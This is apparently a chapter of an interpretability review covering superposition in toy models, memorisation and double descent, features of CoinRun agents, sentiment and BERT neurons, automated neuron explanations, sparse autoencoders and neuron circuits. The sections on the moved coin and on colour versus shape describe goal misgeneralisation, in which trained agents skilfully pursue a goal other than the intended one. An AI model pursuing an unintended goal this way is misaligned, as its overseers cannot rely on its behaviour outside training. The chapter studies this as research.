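Varma and colleagues could follow the effect of a smaller training set inside their networks because they already knew the rule for modular addition. For most tasks nobody knows the rule, so it would be useful if training on fewer or less varied examples left a recognisable trace in the units. Networks trained on artificial data are a good place to look for one, because researchers design the inputs and know exactly which features they contain.

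### Five features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used such data to study how a network stores more features than it has units. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for the strength of each feature. A feature is absent (0) with probability $S$ and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ hidden units, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

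$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer. The network uses the same weights to turn the hidden activations back into features, and adds a constant $b_i$, called a bias, to each one. Training reduces the squared error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

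With five features and two hidden units, the solution depends on how often features occur. If all five are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a direction each, at right angles, and drops the rest. If each feature is absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon. Putting the first corner on the axis of unit 1 gives these activations:

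| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 responds to all five features and unit 2 to four of them. Someone looking for what most activates unit 2 would find B and then C, although B and C are unrelated.

The hidden units have no ReLU, so turning the pentagon by 18 degrees would change every number in the table but not what the network does. Elhage and colleagues therefore think that asking whether a unit is interpretable makes sense only if something, such as a ReLU, makes its axis special.

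If the features are equally important and appear one at a time at full strength, a rough calculation shows that the pentagon gives less error than storing two features perfectly and dropping three. Dropping three gives a squared error of 1 for each, or 3 in total. With the pentagon, presenting A also produces outputs of 0.31 for B and E and −0.81 for C and D. Without a ReLU at the output, these false signals add 1.5 to the squared error for each feature presented, or 7.5 in total. The ReLU removes the negative signals, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones. The bias also lowers A's output from 1 to 0.69, so the total error is about 0.5.

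The scheme fails when certain features appear together. If A and C are both present at full strength, the sums before the bias are 0.19 for A, 0.19 for C and 0.62 for B. The network then outputs B, the only one of the three that is absent. Such mistakes add little to the training loss if features are rare. When each feature occurs independently in one input in ten, only 8 per cent of inputs contain two or more. But an input that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way could produce the same mistake.

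Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, worked out how many features can be present at once before a network of this form confuses them. They point out that a layer storing more features than it has units can't give each feature its own unit. In their example, two units represent red, green and blue by directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) produce exactly the same activations, so even someone who examined the whole layer could not tell them apart.

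For their main results, they treat features as either present or absent. If the directions are as evenly spread as possible, a layer of $d$ units can correctly identify any combination of up to roughly $\sqrt{d}$ features. For random combinations drawn from $n$ features, the limit is roughly $d/\log n$. Ignoring constant factors, the limits for 10,000 units and a million features are about 100 features in the worst case and 700 in the random case. A layer can therefore handle nearly all random combinations of a given size and still fail on particular ones, so success on typical inputs is weak evidence about unusual inputs.

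### Changing how common a feature is

Elhage and colleagues also tested how changing the data affects the hidden layer. They began with five equally important features, each present in 5 per cent of inputs, and varied the frequency of one. When that feature became more common, the directions of the others moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the arrangement changed abruptly from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, and the network no longer stored the rare feature.

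Suppose E is the rare feature and A stays on the axis of unit 1. The directions for A, B, C and D are then at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The largest change in unit 1 is in its response to D, which goes from −0.81 to 0, although D is exactly as common as before. Someone watching only this unit might conclude that the data about D had changed. Looking at the whole layer makes it clearer what changed, because E no longer has a direction in it.

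How the networks arranged features also depended on which ones occurred together. They tended to place two features at right angles if they always occurred together, and in opposite directions if they never did. When there was too little room, the networks merged two features that always occurred together into a single direction for their sum.

However, two networks can arrange their features differently even after training on the same data. Training often got stuck in an arrangement that was not the best available, so Elhage and colleagues trained the five-feature networks several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) confirms in a similar toy model that the network tends to represent frequent features better than rare ones, but reports that weight decay also works well for changing the degree of superposition. A researcher who saw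 more superposition in one network than in another would have to rule out a difference in weight decay before attributing the difference to the data.

### Storing examples instead of features

Elhage and colleagues gave their networks an unlimited supply of new inputs. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of $T$ examples and varied $T$. The inputs had 10,000 features, and the main experiment used only two hidden units so that the researchers could draw the whole layer. Each feature was present in one input in 1,000, so each example had about ten features. They also scaled every input vector to the same length, which makes examples easier to memorise.

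They plotted the direction $W_i$ of each feature in the layer and, separately, the hidden activations $h$ that each training example produced. With few examples, the feature directions formed a messy scatter, but the examples lay at the $T$ corners of a regular polygon. The network was treating each example as if it were a feature. With many examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. With an intermediate number of examples, neither plot was easy to interpret.

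To measure the change, Henighan and colleagues calculated what share of a dimension each example has to itself:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{|h_i|^4}{\sum_j (h_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

The sum includes example $i$ itself, so an example at right angles to all others scores 1. Examples at the corners of a pentagon each score $1/(1 + 2 \times 0.31^2 + 2 \times 0.81^2)$, or 0.4, which is two dimensions divided among five examples. The same formula with $W$ in place of $h$ gives the score for a feature. As the training set grew, the examples' scores fell and the scores of five features rose.

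The test loss rose before it fell, so in the middle range more data made the network worse on new inputs. Researchers call this pattern double descent. A network that always outputs zeros would score exactly 1 on these inputs, and the peak in the original experiment was slightly worse, at about 1.01. Reconstructing five features out of 10,000 perfectly would lower the loss by only about 0.0005. The network trained on many examples therefore generalises in the sense that it has found real features, but it still reconstructs almost nothing in a new input.

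Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment for the same publication and found the same three regimes. His networks reached the last regime at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and their test loss rose to a peak of around 5,000 instead of 1.01. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn extended the work and also found double descent with a tenth as many features and in several other settings.

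Jermyn then found that when a network switches to features depends on how many times each feature occurs in the training set. Networks with very different feature frequencies all switched once the training set contained each feature roughly ten times, though the pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden units. A feature has to appear in several different combinations before a network can separate it from the examples that contain it. The strength of weight decay did not seem to matter, just as it hardly affected the critical data-set size for modular addition.

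### What one unit shows

Someone who recorded a single unit could easily miss this switch. When a network has memorised five examples, their hidden activations form a pentagon, so unit 1 has activations in the proportions 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. In a network trained on many examples, the unit responds in roughly the same proportions to inputs that each contain one of the five stored features at equal strength, and it stays close to zero for most other inputs. The unit looks polysemantic in both networks, but it responds to several unrelated examples in the first and several unrelated features in the second.

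The list of inputs that activate the unit most does differ between the two networks. In the network trained on many examples, those inputs share a feature, while in the memorising network the top input is a single example with an accidental mixture of about ten features. But to see the difference, an observer has to recognise the shared feature and search the training data, because a memorised example might not appear in any other data set.

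Jermyn's last experiment shows that a small change in the data can alter what the layer stores. He trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The repeated example replaced one of the five features, so the layer stored four features and one memorised input. This is obvious in a plot of the whole layer, but someone looking at a single unit would see only one more unrelated thing that activates the unit.

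Even the plots required knowing the true features. Henighan and colleagues knew them because they had invented them, but nobody has a list of the true features of photographs or text. Henighan and colleagues also expect their account, in which networks memorise examples by storing them as if they were features, to be too simple for real networks.

### An agent trained on a video game

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a case between toy data and the real world. Their agent, a neural network, played CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the right end of each level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train one agent on 100 levels and another on 100,000. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of showing correct answers, and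 only collecting the coin earned a reward.

The network receives one small image at a time and has two kinds of output. The policy gives the probability of each possible action. The value function estimates how likely the agent is to reach the coin, with a discount for the time this will take. Hilton and colleagues wanted to know which units in a middle layer affected the value function, so they calculated an attribution for each. If $a$ is the list of activations in the layer and $F$ is the part of the network that computes the value from them, the attribution of unit $i$ at one position in the image is

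$$a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

This amounts to raising all activations gradually from zero to their actual levels and adding up how much each one contributes to the change in value. The attributions sum to $F(a) - F(0)$, which is the whole change.

They then used a standard method to find a few directions that captured most of the attributions. Most of these directions lay close to single feature maps, so in this network describing directions was nearly the same as describing units. The researchers recognised detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and the edges of platforms.

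To check the descriptions, the researchers changed the weights so that later layers no longer received the signal from one direction. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels in which the agent died on a buzzsaw from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, but did not increase deaths from other causes. This is good evidence that the description is right for ordinary levels. The description is incomplete, however, because making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32.20 per cent, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

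### Rating features by the number of levels

When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, they could no longer make sense of its features. The agent seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, using features that picked out irrelevant background objects. They therefore trained more agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers independently rated eight features of each agent, without being told how many levels it had seen. They considered whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense.

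The table gives the average over the two agents and, for the ratings, also the lowest and highest of the four:

| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) | Range of ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 3.8–52.5 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6.3–22.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10.0–21.3 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 23.8–45.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 53.8–90.0 |
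| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75.0–90.0 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70.0–96.3 |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of the levels they had trained on, so training performance would not have distinguished them.

Hilton and colleagues propose the diversity hypothesis, which concerns levels of abstraction such as visual patterns, objects and rules. At each level, they expect a network generally to develop features that people can interpret when its training data vary enough at that level, and not otherwise. They reason that a network that can succeed by memorising doesn't need to learn general features, and that people can interpret only fairly general ones. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the interpretable features detected objects. The game has few visual patterns and few rules, and features in earlier and later layers were harder to interpret.

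### Which way the inference runs

The researchers set the number of levels themselves, so the experiment supports the claim that varied data leads to interpretable features. The evidence that interpretable features indicate good generalisation is weaker. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on new levels rose by 11 points while the interpretability ratings did not improve. Between 10,000 and 30,000 levels, the ratings rose by 17 points and success by about one point. Testing whether interpretability helps predict generalisation once the number of levels is known would require comparing many agents trained on the same number of levels, and this study has two.

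More varied levels might also produce both interpretable features and good generalisation without either depending on the other. Part of the relationship may come from how the features were rated. A feature lost marks if background objects affected the value, and an agent that has memorised its levels relies on the background, so the ratings are not independent of generalisation.

The ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave a score of 52.5 per cent and the other gave 8.75 per cent. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graphs, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

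The evidence about levels of abstraction also has another explanation. The researchers gave the network five convolutional layers instead of twelve and found that this concentrated the object detectors in one layer, so that layer's special role may owe as much to the network's design as to levels of abstraction. More varied training data did not always help, either. When the researchers constructed images to strongly activate units in CoinRun agents, they got only clouds of colour, and retraining on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics made no noticeable difference. They suspect that the agent could still succeed with simple visual shortcuts, so variety may help only if the network has to handle it to succeed at the task.

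Nobody seems to have directly replicated the rating study. The nearest later support comes from work on invariance. Madan argues in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* that varied training data lead to invariant representations, and that these improve generalisation to out-of-distribution inputs. But an invariant representation is not necessarily easy for a person to describe.

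### The coin that moved

The new levels in the rating study came from the same program as the training levels and also had the coin at the end. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of a slightly different version of CoinRun, then put the coin in random places within reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, collecting it only if they ran into it by chance. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and got the same result.

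During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" always led to the same place, so the agent could not learn from reward which one was the goal. In this failure, now usually called goal misgeneralisation, the agent still plays skilfully but pursues a different goal.

The same team tested the agent published by Hilton and colleagues, and it also ignored the moved coin. That agent had a direction in its activations that responded to coins, and a background shape that happened to look like a coin had once raised its value estimate from 95 to 98 per cent. Anyone predicting its behaviour from this feature would have expected it to go for the coin.

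Hilton and colleagues had noticed the underlying problem, that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, but not this consequence. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three give the right value on every training level, but they give different values when the coin is somewhere else.

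### Whether the features gave a warning

In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues took an agent that ignores the coin and compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

This explains the value estimates well, but it came after the failure and relied partly on images unlike anything in training, which showed the end of a level with no coin. Such an image, like the sentence about a female doctor that Lee and colleagues imagine, separates two descriptions that the training data cannot, but somebody has to think of it. Attribution maps, which show which parts of an image influence the value, gave only a hint. They highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but Koch and colleagues say that,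 judging by the maps, the coin might still have mattered.

Knowing what raises the value estimate was not enough to predict what the agent would do, either, because the policy is a separate output and had learned something else. The researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is during training. If the policy had learned the same goal, the agent should have stayed there or come back. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

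The team looked for the coin feature again in levels with moved coins but found no clear answer. Several features now responded to coins, but some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of where they were. The comparison is hard to interpret because the team used a different version of the game from the one Hilton and colleagues had used to train their agent. The team also used the unusual levels to choose the directions, so a coin direction could have been present but too weak to be selected.

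### How much variety the agents needed

Small changes to the training levels changed the agents' behaviour. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of the time, and even 2 per cent made the failure much rarer. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere. It had never seen a coin near the start during training, so it must have learned something that applied beyond the positions it had trained on.

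These comparisons measure the agents' behaviour, not changes in their units. An ordinary test on levels with the coin at the end would barely show the difference between 0 and 2 per cent, and nobody has shown that the ratings of Hilton and colleagues would show it either. The variety that mattered here was in where the coin was relative to the end of the level, which a researcher can check in the training data without examining the network.

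The proportions of objects in the training data can matter as much as their positions. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting keys was a good strategy because they were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

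An agent can also get the missing variety without rewards. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that trained with the coin on the right and then kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards. According to the paper, this agent learned the correct goal.

Chance can determine which goal an agent learns when the training data fit more than one. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always chose the star, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* examined this choice with over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and traced it to the colour channels of the image. Yellow is strong in both the red and green channels, while red is strong only in the red channel. An agent that had learned to look for green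 would therefore go to the star, whatever its shape, but an agent that relied on the red channel would have no such reason to prefer it.

Which channel an agent used was arbitrary, and retraining with the same procedure but a different random seed (which sets the random choices made in training) could change it. Two agents trained on the same data can therefore differ both in what they detect and in how they behave in a new maze.

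## Neurons in language models

Hilton and colleagues could check whether a feature detected buzzsaws because CoinRun contains only a few kinds of object. Text can be about anything, so a unit in a language model has too many possible meanings for anyone to test them all. Researchers usually call these units neurons. They were enthusiastic about one neuron in 2017, then came to think neurons were the wrong thing to study, and have partly reversed that view in recent work.

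### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. To find out what the network had learned, they ran it on reviews, recorded the activations of all units at the end of each one, and trained a simple classifier on these activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the team noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, one of which tracked sentiment on its own.

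A threshold on this neuron sorted IMDB film reviews by sentiment with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to mean that almost all the network's information about sentiment was in one unit. But the difference would also be small if other units carried the same information. The classifier's training could have hidden this duplication, because it penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours one strong unit over several weaker ones.

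They also fixed the neuron at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews were positive or negative to match, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences. This is much better evidence that the network uses the neuron, because fixing the neuron changes what the network writes.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the classifier needed the neuron. They trained it again with the neuron left out, and then with nothing else. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four data sets:

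| Units available to the classifier | Film-review sentences | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered the score by less than 1 point in every test. Of 1,000 classifiers each trained on a random set of 100 units, most did better on the film-review sentences than the sentiment neuron alone. The other units therefore contain plenty of information about sentiment.

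Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the neuron is not necessary for classifying sentiment. However, they removed it only from the classifier's inputs and left the language model intact. Their result shows that the information is available elsewhere, but not that the network would write the same reviews without the neuron. The same limit applies to the monkey's tree-selective neurons, which researchers removed only from an analysis. Comparing one unit with a hundred also somewhat favours the hundred. Both results can be right if the network has many partial copies of the information and one unusually good copy.

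Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network and again found a sentiment neuron, so the result is not limited to a single training run. Their neuron had the opposite sign, so high activations meant negative reviews.

It is less clear whether "sentiment" is the right description for new text. The description held up well on film reviews, although the network had trained only on product reviews. But Donnelly and Roegiest found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every film-review sentence lowered the full classifier's accuracy from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16 per cent. These additions hardly changed the accuracy of a classifier that used each unit's average activation over the whole text instead of its final activation. One extra word had little effect on accuracy for long reviews, but ten copies lowered it to about 50 per cent.

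These tests used all the units, so they don't isolate the sentiment neuron. But Radford and colleagues had described it as estimating the sentiment of the passage the network is currently reading. If that is right, its final activation predicts a whole review's sentiment only because reviews usually end with the same sentiment they began with.

### One neuron in four collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the meaning of a direction in BERT seems to change with the data set, as does that of a single neuron. Of 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. The sentences from novels that did so described somebody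 taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. When the sentences were those that most activated a neuron, both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets. The figure was 82 per cent for random directions and 14 per cent for randomly chosen sentences. Across four data sets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

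They attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and have something in common. The four data sets also occupy different regions of the space, so each supplies a different group of sentences. The annotators see a real pattern, but it may come from how sentences cluster rather than from anything the neuron represents.

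Pooling the data sets would not necessarily help. Across all neurons, the ranges of the top ten activations did not overlap for 62 per cent of the pairs of data sets. When the ranges do not overlap, the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in the pooled data all come from one data set, so the pattern in the other would be missed.

Some meaning did carry over between data sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0 per cent of neuron–word pairs in the novels and 22.7 per cent in one set of Wikipedia passages. For 5.9 per cent of pairs, both data sets showed a trend in the same direction. That is about twice the 3 per cent expected if the two sets of trends were unrelated, but most trends in one data set were absent from the other.

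The experiment provides only limited evidence about neurons because its "neurons" were the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a sentence, not the units inside the layer that each pass through their own nonlinear function. Such functions are mainly what distinguish the unit axes from other directions, so it is not very surprising that random directions looked just as meaningful here.

The description can also depend on the threshold for counting an example as "strongly activating". Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show for image models that moving this threshold slightly can replace many of the examples and change what a feature appears to mean. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), however, argues that neurons which promote one particular next word may behave more consistently. For each neuron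 it studied, the most activating prompts came from at least two different collections of text. But it studied these neurons only near their maximum activation, which leaves out most of the text on which they are active.

### Descriptions written by GPT-4

Reading top sentences by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 received some text with a neuron's activation on each word and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The team did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model than GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4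 can explain the workings of AI* reports that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones, and that the method worked less well on larger models.

About 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6 per cent, scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these on new sentences. For each one, they had another language model write sentences containing words that the description covered, and they searched a large collection of text for other words that activated the neuron.

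On average, a neuron was active for 64 per cent of the words its description covered, and the description covered 50 per cent of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". Another, described as responding to four-digit years, was active for 1959 but not 2003.

Descriptions can get high scores despite such errors because Bills and colleagues calculated each score from only ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5 per cent. A description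 that is wrong about half the words it covers would therefore nearly always get a perfect score.

The descriptions were still far better than chance, since descriptions paired with random neurons predicted essentially nothing. But much of the advantage disappeared when Huang and colleagues trained a weighted combination of neurons to detect what a description covered. The single neurons had an F1 score, which combines the two percentages above, of 0.56. A combination of 16 neurons with similar descriptions scored 0.73, and a combination of 16 random neurons scored 0.69. The random neurons jointly contained most of the information, as did the random sets of units in the sentiment experiment.

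Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their descriptions suggested. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its activation on a different year. If the neuron carries the year to the output, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had such causal roles. However, several neurons in a layer often share a description, so redundancy could be hiding these roles.

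### A bound on how wrong a description can be

A description of a neuron may fit the examples used to find it but not new ones, just as a network may fit its training data but do badly on a test. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this comparison precise. Training a network means finding one that matches human labels, while describing a neuron means finding a human concept that matches it. This similarity lets them adapt the mathematics of generalisation to neuron descriptions. They work with image models, but their argument would also apply to text.

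Suppose a researcher chooses from a fixed list $C$ of concepts, using $n$ independently sampled images. For each concept $c$, the match with neuron $f$ is the share of images on which they agree, meaning that the neuron is active and the concept is present, or neither. Write $\widehat{\text{sim}}(f,c)$ for the match on the sample and $\text{sim}(f,c)$ for the match over all images from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept on the list then satisfies

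$$\left|\widehat{\text{sim}}(f,c) - \text{sim}(f,c)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.023. The concept that matches best on the sample is then at most 0.046 (twice that) worse than the best concept on the list. A longer list requires more images because it is more likely to contain a concept that matches by luck.

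The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for rare concepts. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, the neuron is active on 5 per cent of images and the concept appears in 0.1 per cent. The neuron's activity matches the concept's presence or absence on 95.1 per cent of images, mostly because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept usually absent. But only 1.8 per cent of the images that activate the neuron contain the concept, and the match would still be 95.0 per cent if the concept never appeared.

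One could instead measure how often the neuron is active when the concept is present. But only about ten of 10,000 images contain this concept, and replacing $n$ with 10 gives a bound of 0.73, which guarantees almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

The bound also covers only new samples from the same source, so one calculated from Quora questions would not show whether the description of neuron 221 holds on Wikipedia. Yan and colleagues' second method resamples the images many times and returns a set of plausible concepts instead of one. It measures how much the answer depends on which examples were sampled, but resampling Quora questions cannot test the description on text that isn't among them, such as a sentence about the Battle of Britain.

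The opening example is a chest X-ray model with a neuron that seems to detect cloudy areas of the lung but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If the cloudy areas and the markings always occur together in the sample's source, as doctors and men do in the translation example, the bound does not distinguish between the two descriptions of the neuron. It also gives no information about the neuron's causal role.

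### Why researchers turned to learned features

By 2023, there were good reasons to doubt that neurons were the right units to describe. Many responded to several unrelated things, which superposition could explain. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons also respond this way without superposition if a network stores its features at right angles to one another but not along the neurons' axes. If features lie along directions that mix many neurons, one has to find those directions before describing them.

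Sparse autoencoders, which had revealed the missing curve detectors, are a way of finding them. A sparse autoencoder takes the list $x$ of activations at some point in the model and computes a longer list $f$ of features,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + b'\big)$$

and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ and $b'$ so that the rebuilt list is accurate although only a few features are active at a time. The autoencoders that feature in the comparison below have eight times as many features as activations. Each feature is a direction that the autoencoder found useful for rebuilding the activations, and researchers hope that it has one meaning. By mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they were extracting such features from models with billions of weights.

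The method has several limitations. The rebuilt activations are never exact, and whatever the features miss goes into an error term that nobody can interpret. One concept may split into several features, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for cities may not respond to Dallas because a separate Dallas feature responds instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists features that are never active, duplicate features, and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed.

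Training an autoencoder for each part of the model also takes extra compute. Researchers who follow a model through its training or fine-tuning have to spend that compute repeatedly, whereas the model's own neurons are available at every step.

Learned features still need descriptions. Researchers have used language models to write these too, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), and the descriptions need the same tests on new text. An autoencoder learns its features from a sample of text, so it may miss features that matter in other text.

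### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons partly because they had been measuring the wrong numbers. Each layer of the language models they studied contains an MLP, a small network that processes each token (roughly a word) separately. In each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, the MLP computes 14,336 activations using a nonlinear function. An output projection then turns these into 4,096 weighted sums, which the layer passes on.

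Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had treated these 4,096 sums as the neurons. Each of the 14,336 activations contributes to every sum, so preserving the effect of one activation may require keeping a large share of the sums. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations from before the projection and needed circuits about 100 times smaller.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement. The model reads the beginning of a sentence and has to continue with the right form of a verb:

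| Construction | Beginning of sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each construction, they had 300 training pairs, each made up of a sentence and a version with its subject switched between singular and plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They scored every neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two versions by an estimate of how much that activation affects the choice of verb. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring neurons, which they then tested on 40 held-out pairs.

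Let $m$ be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over sentences. To test a circuit $C$, they fixed all other neurons at their average activations and measured $m(C)$. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving the others alone, which gives $m(\overline{C})$. With $m(M)$ for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every neuron fixed, the two measures are

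$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the right verb leads by 4 points in the intact model and by 0 when every neuron is fixed. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit still has a lead of 0.2, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the neurons outside it cannot produce the lead on their own. Completeness is useful for detecting redundancy, since any outside neurons that duplicated the circuit's work would keep $m(\overline{C})$ high.

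About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, partly because of how the team estimated each neuron's effect. With integrated gradients, a version of the method that Hilton and colleagues used on CoinRun, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features did. Neurons did about as well as the features with RelP, a newer method that treats the model's nonlinear parts as constant for a given sentence and needs one calculation instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. In two other models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons also came close to autoencoder features, and larger autoencoders made little difference.

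This is strong evidence that neurons can form a compact circuit, but the figure of 200 needs qualification. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each word, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. They fixed only MLP neurons, so the attention layers could still carry information from the subject to the verb. And fixing a neuron at its average over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons mainly have to supply the difference between singular and plural.

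A list of neurons also leaves out how they interact. When the team kept only the most important connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80 per cent faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read one by one.

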